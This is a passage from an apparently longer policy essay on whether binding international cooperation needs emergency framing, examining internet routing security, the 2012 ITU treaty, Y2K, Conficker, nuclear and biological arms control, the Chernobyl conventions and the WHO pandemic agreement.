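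Engineers have since built a two-step defence. First, the holder of a block of addresses signs a cryptographic record of which network may announce it, and the regional registries vouch for the signature. Second, other networks compare the announcements they receive with these records and drop any that conflict. The table applies this defence to the YouTube case.

| Who announces YouTube's addresses | Has YouTube signed a record naming its own network? | What a filtering network does |
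|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Yes | Accepts the route as valid |
| Pakistan Telecom | Yes | Drops the route as invalid |
| Either | No | Accepts the route as unknown |

Signing is cheap and protects the signer's own addresses, as long as other networks filter. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that operators put off filtering because they worry about losing traffic, have old internal systems or fear blocking legitimate routes by mistake. Filtering is also the closest the internet's technical rules come to a collaboration problem, because much of the benefit goes to other operators' customers. Suppose filtering costs an operator 5 a year, saves its own customers 2 in outages and saves everyone else 10. The total benefit of 12 exceeds the cost, but even an operator that counts its customers' savings as its own is 3 worse off.

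Adoption was slow. The IETF published the core design in 2012. Twelve years later, in May 2024, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reported that signed records covered most routes for the older and more widely used kind of address. On 29 June 2026, they covered 67.43% of all announced routes (1,065,730 of 1,580,470), according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026). Filtering lags behind and varies widely. In March 2026 APNIC put it at a little over 22% in Indonesia and 65% in Myanmar.

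Partial filtering helps if it includes the few large carriers that pass traffic between all the other networks, because a false route doesn't get far once they reject it. IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* reports that one of these carriers, Sparkle, began dropping invalid routes in February 2026, joining Deutsche Telekom and Bell Canada. Kentik (2025), a network analysis company, tracked invalid test routes and found that they now spread less widely. China was long the biggest holdout on signing, but Kentik found that Chinese networks then signed the vast majority of their routes within weeks. That speed suggests a central decision, though it doesn't show why one was made.

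Filtering can also work as a penalty. In January 2024 a hacker got into the registry account of the Spanish operator Orange España and changed its signed records so that many of its genuine routes looked false. Filtering networks dropped those routes, and Orange's customers lost service. A network that announces false routes faces the same penalty. But a network that refuses to sign its routes loses nothing, because filtering networks accept unsigned routes. To punish it, they would have to reject all unsigned routes, which make up about a third of the routes on the internet.

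The defence is also incomplete, because an attacker can forge a path that appears to end at the right network. A newer type of signed record, which lists a network's legitimate providers, should make this harder, but APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found that only about 0.5% of networks had published one.

Some officials did present routing as a matter of national security. The US Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into it within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In June 2024 the commission proposed that large broadband companies report on their plans for secure routing. By then operators had signed most of the older type of route, so a legal duty cannot explain that progress. Official attention may have helped more recently inside government. ARIN, the North American address registry, says that 20% of the government organizations it serves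 had registered for the signing system by early 2026, up from 7.6% a year before.

### Security and state control at Dubai

Governments do have a treaty on international telecommunications, agreed in 1988 through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. When they met in Dubai in December 2012 to revise it, eighty-nine states signed the new version, but the United States and more than fifty others did not.

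Two short articles drew much of the opposition. In ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013), Article 6 commits states to "endeavour to ensure the security and robustness" of international networks, and Article 7 asks them to try to limit unsolicited bulk messages. A separate resolution envisioned a bigger role for the ITU in internet governance. Inside Global Tech's *New ITU Regulations Face En Masse Rejection* (2012) reports that states refused to sign over these three points. The American ambassador, Terry Kramer, objected that governments should not be the ones to determine internet policy.

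The wording was mild, since a promise to "endeavour" is hard to break and the treaty expressly excluded the content of communications. But American officials worried about what other governments might do with it. Strickling (2012), in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Strickling at the PLI/FCBA Telecommunications Policy & Regulation*, said his delegation had gone to Dubai determined to keep the internet out of the treaty, and both houses of Congress had backed that position unanimously. He was defending his own government's refusal to sign, and states that signed could reply that a system run largely by American companies and engineers was hardly neutral.

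States already disagreed about who should control the internet, and provisions on security and spam gave them something specific to fight over, so the word "security" alone did not wreck the conference. Still, the episode shows that security language can make agreement harder when some parties read it as a claim to power. The technical system also depended little on the new treaty. Non-signatories remained bound by the 1988 text, as ITU's *How many countries signed the treaty on the spot in Dubai?* explains, and their networks kept exchanging traffic with everyone else's.

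### The year 2000 problem and the Conficker worm

Technicians from rival states have also worked together under real urgency. In the late 1990s many computers stored years as two digits, so they might have mistaken 2000 for 1900 and failed. In February 1999 governments set up the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a small coordinating body under UN auspices, with World Bank money. In its final report (2000), the Center counted officials and private partners in more than 170 countries. It attributed their cooperation to a "common menace", each country's dependence on its neighbours' systems, and a deadline nobody could move.

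This was emergency framing, and it seems to have helped. But governments shared advice and test results without accepting any binding limit, and each had its own reasons to repair its own computers. It is still uncertain how large the danger was. Critics noted that countries that had spent little fared about as well as those that had spent a lot. The centre replied that late starters had benefited from better tools, which cut the cost of repairs from $1–2 per line of code in 1996 to a few cents.

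The most striking cooperation involved nuclear weapons. American and Russian officials feared that a computer error might look like a missile attack. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center* reported that Russia broke off talks in spring 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia but later agreed to take part. From 21 December to 16 January, eighteen Russian officers watched for launches alongside Americans at an air force base in Colorado. Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* reports that the two presidents agreed in June 2000 to set up a permanent centre in Moscow. The risk of a false alarm remained, but there was no longer a deadline, and the project stalled over missile defence, a change of American president and details such as Russian tax policy. A year later the intended building stood abandoned, and local teenagers were reportedly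 drinking in it.

Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008, prompted a similar burst of effort. Each day infected machines generated a list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions, so the worm's author needed to register only one. Microsoft, ICANN, security researchers and domain registries began registering or blocking every address on the list in advance. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study based on interviews with participants, reports that they expected trouble getting China's help, but the .cn registry agreed quickly. Sharing the resulting data between China and the United States was more contentious.

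Conficker's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day across about 110 top-level domains, most of them national. Each infected machine tried 500 of them a day. If the names were evenly spread, that would be four or five under each domain (500 ÷ 110), so a single uncooperative registry could leave an opening if the author registered a few hundred names there. ICANN could waive contract terms to help the generic registries take part, but it could only ask the national ones to help. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) notes that some refused to block names without a court order. One accused ICANN of threatening it, but the great majority helped.

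The press expected a catastrophe on 1 April 2009, when the new version was due to start contacting its addresses, and nothing happened. The working group had not expected one that day, but its members regarded the worm as a grave threat, and that belief drove them to work nights and weekends. Keeping up the effort was harder. Some national registries later stopped blocking names for the newer version, citing the cost and doubts about their legal powers, while millions of computers remained infected.

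### Compatibility and restraint

A defender of the necessity claim can reasonably argue that it doesn't cover most of this case. The claim concerns states that give up something they want, and states give up very little by using BGP. A government can run the same protocols as everyone else while censoring its citizens, spying on foreigners and attacking other countries' networks. China and the United States share these standards because disconnection would badly hurt them both. This is useful evidence that rivals can keep common technical rules for decades without a treaty or a shared fear, but it applies only to coordination problems.

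Routing security is more relevant, because the danger was real and filtering placed a burden on operators. But it doesn't refute the claim, because the operators who accepted the burden were mostly companies, the burden was small compared with giving up a weapon or a major industry, and no state took on an obligation. It does show that free-riding can shrink without an emergency when tools are cheap and a few large operators' choices protect many others. Signing took more than a decade to cover most routes, which might be too long for a more dangerous technology.

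The IETF's methods would also be hard to use in a negotiation over restraint. Resnick rejects "horse-trading", in which two sides drop their objections to each other's proposals, because it leaves the technical faults in both proposals. Treaty negotiators depend on such bargains. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol after industrialized countries offered to pay, and no technical argument about refrigerants could have replaced that offer.

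Governments have tried to negotiate restraint in cyberspace through the United Nations, where they have discussed it as a question of international security since the late 1990s. Rice and Lindsey Curtet think this framing helps because states find it easier to talk about security and the use of a technology than about controlling innovation on ethical grounds. The talks have produced eleven norms of responsible behaviour, including protection for critical infrastructure, but all are voluntary. Some agreements on cybercrime are binding, such as the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, which has 76 parties. They require governments to pursue criminals, which is much easier for governments to accept than a limit on their own cyberattacks.

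## Nuclear and biological weapons: what security framing produced

If the claim that binding cooperation requires emergency framing is limited to technologies with military value, it rests mostly on arms control. Governments talked about survival far more in weapons negotiations than in those over refrigerants or airliners, and three weapons negotiations support the claim most strongly. In 1946 governments tried to put atomic energy under international control and failed. In 1968 they concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits who may have nuclear weapons, and in 1972 the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons altogether.

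### The plan for atomic energy, 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created a commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful and ridding national arsenals of atomic weapons. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented its plan. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told delegates they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" and had to choose between world peace and world destruction. He said they represented the peoples of the world as well as their governments, and warned that "to delay may be to die". The speech presented atomic weapons both as a threat to humanity's security and as an emergency.

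Baruch had adapted a scheme by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose consultants included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, held out little hope for a simple promise to outlaw atomic weapons. The consultants also thought inspection would not be enough, because the same materials could fuel a power station or a bomb. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors who found anyone else running such a plant would have clear evidence of a violation, without having to prove what the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would gain a large advantage if the scheme collapsed.

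Baruch kept the authority but left more of the mining to private companies. He also wanted swift punishment for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. He wanted to keep the veto and let each state set penalties in its own law.

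Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain why the order of inspection and disarmament was so hard to settle. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium deposits, including those in the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that his government was asking them to give up both before it decided whether to continue with the deal. Gromyko's order would have made the United States disarm before it had any assurance that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb. Inspections thorough enough to provide that assurance would have exposed secrets that Moscow considered vital to its defence.

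At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it never became binding. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe count fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe name the widespread fear that atomic weapons would wipe out cities in the next major war as one reason officials took such a radical plan seriously. They also cite the war just ended, the rebuilding of international institutions and the prestige of the scientists. But President Truman lost interest by the middle of 1946, as he came to see Soviet foreign policy as aggressive. News of a Soviet spy ring that February had already weakened public support. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project,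 told Congress that if the world was to have atomic weapons, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". He usually estimated that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, which made an arms race look easy to win.

Stalin seems to have spoken in favour of international control without accepting it. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his personal files, a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the Soviet position looked weak because it appeared to oppose verification. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. But he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin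 would never have given up the bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan faced more than enough obstacles to make it fail, and that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. They can imagine it succeeding only in very different circumstances, such as less conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union in Europe and Asia, more equal military strength, or leaders who were far more worried about an arms race. Defenders of the claim that emergency framing is necessary can fairly point to the last condition. Baruch framed the bomb as a threat to humanity, but Truman only half accepted this and Stalin apparently did not accept it at all, so macrosecuritization never happened.

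### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

Ireland began pressing the United Nations for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the danger vivid, and the following March President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. The preamble to the resulting Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to the devastation that a nuclear war would bring to all mankind. The treaty's negotiators used security framing throughout, but they spent years drafting it, which governments rarely do when they think exceptional action cannot wait.

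Both superpowers also had national reasons to agree. The Soviet Union badly wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, and the United States did not want its allies or anyone else to start wars that it might be drawn into. National securitization helped the two rivals agree because each saw a threat in third countries, although Sears expected it to divide rivals.

Under the NPT, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. All other members promise never to make or acquire any. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and receive help with it, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The promises not to acquire weapons and to negotiate are both legally binding, but only the first is specific. The promise to negotiate has no deadline, so a government can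 always say it is still trying.

A member can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Although the preamble refers to mankind, each government can judge for itself when its own security comes first. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks compliance with the NPT. Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check these declarations against what they find. NPT members may supply nuclear material or equipment to these states only if the IAEA can inspect how it is used, so a state that refuses inspection risks losing its suppliers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agency cannot punish violators itself. Its board can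 report a violation to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions, but the NPT's five nuclear powers are the Council's permanent members, and each can veto them.

This approach had mixed results in Iran. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and inspectors then found that the government had broken its obligations. After years of sanctions and talks, Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspection in 2015. The United States left that agreement in 2018, although the IAEA still reported that Iran was complying, and Iran later reduced its compliance. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

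About 190 states have joined the NPT, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American protection and pressure also kept several allies from building bombs. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), conclude that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has failed. If they are right, governments accepted the NPT's binding limits without macrosecuritization. Security framing was still involved, because the states that drafted the treaty saw proliferation as a threat to their own survival.

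### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968. At the time, diplomats usually treated biological and chemical weapons together, as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had when it banned their use in war. Britain wanted to separate them because it thought a ban on biological weapons would be easier to get.

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. He warned that they could cause global epidemics and said that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". The preamble to the Biological Weapons Convention likewise says that governments are acting for the sake of all mankind. Judging by these statements, biological weapons are a very good example of a weapon that was framed as a danger to humanity and then banned.

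Nixon's private reasons were more practical than his public ones. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2007) reports that American military officials saw little use for biological weapons, either on the battlefield or as a deterrent. Nixon reportedly told his staff, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." He had made the decision after the kind of interagency review that governments carry out on many weapons programmes.

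If biological weapons add nothing to what a government's nuclear weapons already do, it doesn't face a prisoner's dilemma over them. Giving them up saves the cost of maintaining them, whatever its rival does, so the government has a reason to do so even without a treaty or inspections. But a rival that values the weapons at more than they cost still has a reason to keep them, particularly if nobody will check.

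The UN General Assembly approved the Biological Weapons Convention by 110 votes to none in December 1971. It opened for signature the following April and came into force in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, and had to destroy any weapons they held or convert them to peaceful use. These duties also bind the great powers, so the convention requires more of those countries than the NPT does. But the convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto any action.

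The Soviet Union broke the convention on a huge scale. After signing it, the government expanded its weapons programme behind a network of ostensibly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments suspected the truth, but the outside world did not learn how large the programme was until its scientists began to defect in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

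Without inspection, a penalty must be very large to deter cheating. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain from cheating. Soviet leaders had little reason to expect any penalty, because there were no inspectors and the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated over a system of declarations and visits from 1994 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to worries about proprietary information. That autumn somebody posted anthrax spores to American senators and journalists, killing five people. In November President George W. Bush said that rogue states and terrorists "possess these weapons and are willing to use them". Emergency framing was about as intense as it ever gets, and its main audience was the US government, which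 still did not accept the inspections and in December tried to end the negotiating group's mandate.

Two more states joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 2025, bringing the total to 190, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that monitors arms control. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (Giordano, 2025) notes that the convention still has no standing verification system. The United States has, however, announced plans to use AI to help monitor compliance.

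### Sears's explanation, and the Soviet exception

Sears studied both the atomic energy talks and the biological weapons negotiations, and the three conditions in his theory did differ between them.

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Biological weapons, 1969–72 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stability of the distribution of power** | Low: an American monopoly that others wanted to end, and a Europe whose borders and governments were in dispute | Higher: rough nuclear parity, with talks on limiting missiles under way |
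| **Domestic actors** | Scientists for international control, but Groves, the armed services and many in Congress against it | Scientists for a ban, and American armed forces with little attachment to the weapons |
| **Leaders' beliefs** | Truman unsure, and Stalin determined to have the bomb | Nixon willing to give the weapons up, and Soviet leaders willing to sign but secretly not to stop |

The American side fits well. Scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson lobbied Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger for a ban, and faced much weaker opposition than Oppenheimer had. But all three conditions differed between the nuclear and biological cases, so comparing the two cannot show which conditions mattered, or whether all three did.

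Nuclear and biological weapons also differed in military value, which may explain more than any of Sears's variables. The armed services had little attachment to germ weapons because they had little use for them. Nixon thought germ weapons were useless, which is different from thinking they threatened humanity, though he may have thought both. Chemical weapons are a helpful comparison because campaigners condemned them alongside germ weapons and governments negotiated over both in the same forum. But armies had a use for chemical weapons, and governments did not agree to ban their possession until the 1990s, in a convention that does have inspectors. The framing was not identical, since chemical weapons are less likely to cause an epidemic, but military usefulness seems to explain much of the difference.

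Soviet behaviour is harder to reconcile with the idea that the great powers reached a consensus. Soviet leaders faced the same stable balance of power as Nixon and signed the same treaty text about mankind, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, who helped run it before he defected, later said that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation. On that evidence, the national narrative prevailed in Moscow. Sears's framework can account for this, since Soviet scientists had no free press or legislature through which to oppose the military, but it then explains the cheating better than the agreement. The signatures alone are weak evidence that macrosecuritization took place.

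### How the bomb became hard to give up

Timing may help explain why no later plan for international control of atomic energy came as close to adoption as Baruch's. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* treats the bomb as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people agree on a technology's dangers only once they depend on it.

In 1946 the few existing atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilization. The threat to humanity was still a forecast, and a leader could doubt it without being obviously foolish. By the time the United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of much more powerful hydrogen bombs, the danger was plain, but both countries had built their defences and alliances around these weapons.

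The article adds a reason why wide agreement on the danger did not end this dependence. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, but that a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. Suppose deterrence has a 1% chance of failing in any year. A president who serves for four years faces a risk of about 4%, and may well think it worth taking. Over a century the risk is about 63%, but most of it falls on people who cannot vote yet. Surveys during the Cold War and since have found that many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war could well kill them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems, partly because it seemed distant and partly because they felt unable to do anything about it. This is a problem for advocates of emergency framing, because the public largely accepted that the threat was real but did not demand exceptional action.

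Lock-in has not been total. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But no great power has given up all its nuclear weapons, and Nixon could renounce biological weapons so easily partly because he was relying on nuclear ones. An earlier consensus on the danger would probably not have been enough to produce a binding agreement in 1946, since Stalin wanted the bomb mainly because the Americans had it.

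### Could governments have agreed without it?

Security framing is not sufficient for binding cooperation. Baruch presented his plan with warnings of destruction, but it produced no limit, and the alarm of 2001 produced no inspections. It is much harder to tell from weapons whether such framing is necessary, because officials who negotiate over them almost always talk about survival. Weapons threaten survival by design, so officials would probably talk this way whether or not it had any effect. There is no comparable group of weapons treaties negotiated without such talk, so its presence at every success proves little.

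The NPT is difficult to imagine without security framing. A government deciding whether to renounce nuclear weapons is making a decision about its own defence, even if nobody describes the weapons as a threat to humanity. The treaty is easier to imagine without emergency framing. The superpowers wanted to keep the number of nuclear powers small, and most other states had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, so those states gave up little by joining and gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build one.

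The Biological Weapons Convention might well have come about with less security framing. The United States had already decided that biological weapons were not worth keeping, and disgust at germ warfare went back at least to the 1920s. Nixon's fear of epidemics may have encouraged him to announce the decision publicly instead of quietly closing the programme, but the review of the weapons' military usefulness had given him enough reason to close it. The convention is therefore a possible counterexample to the narrower claim about military technology, but a weak one, because the United States did not much want the weapons it gave up and the Soviet Union, which did want them, cheated.

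Later agreements between the two largest nuclear powers came closer to a real sacrifice. The START treaties, the first of which came into force in 1994, cut long-range nuclear weapons that both sides valued and let each inspect the other's sites. Because the two arsenals were roughly equal, negotiators could trade similar cuts, which Baruch and Gromyko could not do. Intense public fear of nuclear war in the 1980s preceded the first treaty, so START doesn't show that restraint is possible without security framing, but the treaties themselves set limits on the numbers of warheads, missiles and bombers. Russia stopped inspections under the last of these treaties, New START, in 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired in February 2026.

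## Chernobyl and COVID-19: agreements after a shock

A shock is easier to separate from the words people use about it when it comes from an accident or epidemic than when it comes from a weapon. A reactor accident can spread fallout over a continent without any government claiming that humanity might not survive. If governments then accept binding duties in ordinary language, the shock itself may explain some of the cooperation that advocates credit to emergency framing.

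### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operators' mistakes melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people fled. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a reactor accident and cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier. The Option Space, an online publication on AI and geopolitics, includes the accident in a study of "warning shots", events that make a larger future danger seem real. American regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body. Foreign governments studied the American reports and reviewed their own plants. In 1982 the IAEA began sending safety teams to plants whose governments invited them, but governments did not negotiate a treaty.

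On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not disclose the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation and Sweden demanded an explanation. Fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany, and Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted two binding conventions.

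In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale, as Chernobyl had, but the IAEA's members produced only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment on reactor safety, but in 2015 governments adopted a voluntary declaration instead.

### What the Chernobyl conventions require

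The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The state responsible for notification must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then send them whatever it knows about the cause, the amount released, the weather and its own protective measures. The duty covers any reactor "wherever located", as well as fuel plants, waste sites and nuclear transport. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

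The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* requires even less. Members tell the agency which experts and equipment they could provide. If one member asks another for help, the second must reply promptly, but it decides whether to help and on what terms.

Neither convention restricts how members design or run their reactors, or requires them to close badly run ones. The notification convention requires a member to warn its neighbours when something goes wrong, but sets no penalty for a late warning. Members can refuse to submit their disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, and can leave on a year's notice.

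Sweden's detectors had shown that secrecy about a large release had little value, so governments gave up little by promising to report one. This helps explain how quickly the notification convention became law. It needed only three states to accept it, and the United Nations Treaty Series (1986) records that Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the first day. It came into force a month later.

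The convention's preamble uses calm language. It notes that states have taken "comprehensive measures" to keep nuclear activities safe and that early information can reduce the harm across borders. Unlike the preambles to the weapons treaties, it does not mention the survival of mankind.

Mikhail Gorbachev did frame Chernobyl as a security issue, but mostly when discussing weapons. In a televised speech on 14 May 1986, he proposed an international system for warning of reactor accidents. He also said the disaster showed what a nuclear war would do to mankind, extended a Soviet pause in nuclear testing and urged the United States to join it. Governments agreed on the warning system within months. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in early 1987. A test ban would have required far more of governments than a duty to report accidents, so the comparison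 can't show that the stronger language did harm. But it does show that the same shock could produce a binding agreement on a modest proposal without producing one on a proposal tied to survival.

### When a shock opens a policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why some shocks change policy and others don't. As The Option Space summarizes it, three things have to coincide: people must recognize a problem, experts must have a workable solution ready, and the politics must be favourable, perhaps because the public mood has shifted or a new leader has taken office. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window. It may close quickly, so somebody has to be ready to push a proposal through.

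The Option Space applies this account to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the same reasoning can be extended to Fukushima.

| | Problem | Ready solution | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three Mile Island, 1979** | Weak regulation in one country | New American rules | No foreign country had suffered harm or needed a treaty |
| **Chernobyl, 1986** | No general duty to warn neighbours | Voluntary IAEA guidelines on warning and assistance | Affected states wanted warnings, and Gorbachev was promising openness |
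| **Fukushima, 2011** | Reactors unprepared for extreme events | Stricter safety standards, already available as IAEA guidance | Too few governments wanted those standards to become binding |

Having a solution ready was especially important after Chernobyl. The IAEA had published guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, so drafters could turn existing advice into law. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, governments already had a duty to warn one another. The remaining problem was how to make reactors safer, and binding safety rules would have imposed costs on every country that ran reactors.

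Kingdon's account is more useful for organizing the history than for predicting it. He developed it by studying the American federal government, where a president and Congress can pass a law that binds everyone, whereas a treaty needs the consent of each state. To test the account, researchers would also have to judge whether the politics were favourable using only evidence available before the result was known. Otherwise, they might call the politics favourable just because an agreement followed.

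### Why the IAEA mattered

In the spring of 1986, Western governments might not have trusted a conference called by the Soviet Union, and Moscow might well have stayed away from one called by the West. Both sides already belonged to the IAEA, which employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers. According to The Option Space, other international bodies rarely had both. Permanent members could veto action in the Security Council, the General Assembly had little nuclear expertise, and the Soviet Union did not belong to the OECD, a group of mostly Western economies. The study concludes that without the IAEA, governments would probably have needed years to reach agreement.

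That is plausible, though the study's comparisons can't establish how long they would have taken. It cites the nine years governments spent negotiating the law of the sea, but those governments were dividing up fisheries and seabed minerals. The treaty banning landmines is a closer comparison, and it took 14 months without an established body to draft it. On that evidence, the IAEA may have saved months rather than years.

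Three Mile Island prompted the IAEA to strengthen its safety programmes, which helped prepare the agency for Chernobyl. After 1986, the American industry's inspection body became the model for a worldwide association of plant operators. A shock that produces no treaty can still leave behind institutions that governments and companies use after the next one.

### COVID-19: an emergency that everyone recognized

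The COVID-19 pandemic is a harder test of emergency framing. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency in January 2020, and governments closed borders and confined people to their homes. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) from the London think tank Chatham House, gives estimates of excess deaths ranging from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. It also cites research finding that British policymakers framed the virus as a security threat, which let them use otherwise unavailable resources. In many countries this was securitization in the full sense, since people accepted measures they would have rejected a few months earlier.

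Most of those measures protected only the population of the country that took them. Rich governments bought vaccines for their own citizens first, and COVAX, the international scheme for sharing doses, fell well short of its goals. Emergency framing had given leaders unusual powers at home but no authority over other countries' vaccine supplies.

WHO's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, almost two years after the emergency began. The World Health Assembly adopted the *WHO Pandemic Agreement* on 20 May 2025, two years after WHO declared the emergency over. In committee, 124 members voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained, according to Health Policy Watch.

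The agreement will be legally binding on states that ratify it, but many of its duties leave governments wide discretion. Each party must develop plans for preventing and detecting outbreaks, "subject to the availability of resources". Those plans must cover laboratory safety, which is the closest the articles on prevention come to restricting a dangerous technology. Those articles don't ban any kind of experiment. During a pandemic, a party must "consider" setting aside some of its vaccines for countries in need, so it can meet this obligation and still refuse. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* explains that the agreement also gives WHO no authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

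Negotiators left the most valuable exchange to an annex. Countries would share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and companies that used them would share the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. Article 12 already sets some terms ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would make 20% of its output available to WHO, donating at least half of that and offering the rest at affordable prices. Binding contracts between WHO and the companies would create these duties.

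Governments still disagree about how to make that exchange work. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, describes an African proposal to keep samples and data under the control of countries or regions. Manufacturers would get access only after accepting the data terms and signing a contract to share benefits. This would work like an access sanction, but it would be much less effective if companies could get the genetic sequences elsewhere. Pakistan's delegate acknowledged that some participants think companies can, but replied that an agreed system would still offer lawful and traceable access.

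Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex. After the ninth round of talks ended on 13 November, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress but no agreement, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). More rounds will follow in January, February and March, and governments now aim to finish by May 2027. Ramakrishnan reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) that in September several delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group, but the slow pace of the talks fits the report.

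States cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex. According to WHO, the agreement then comes into force 30 days after its 60th ratification. As of early December 2026, nearly seven years after the emergency began, no state has signed or ratified the agreement, so it is not binding on any of them.

Governments moved faster when they changed rules that already existed. WHO's International Health Regulations bind every member that does not opt out. Within two years of the 2003 SARS outbreak, members adopted stronger duties to report disease. They amended the regulations again in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most members in September 2025, although the United States rejected them. Having an existing institution helped with the regulations, but it was not enough to settle the dispute over who gets vaccines, even though members had a 2011 framework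 for sharing influenza viruses and vaccines as a model for the annex.

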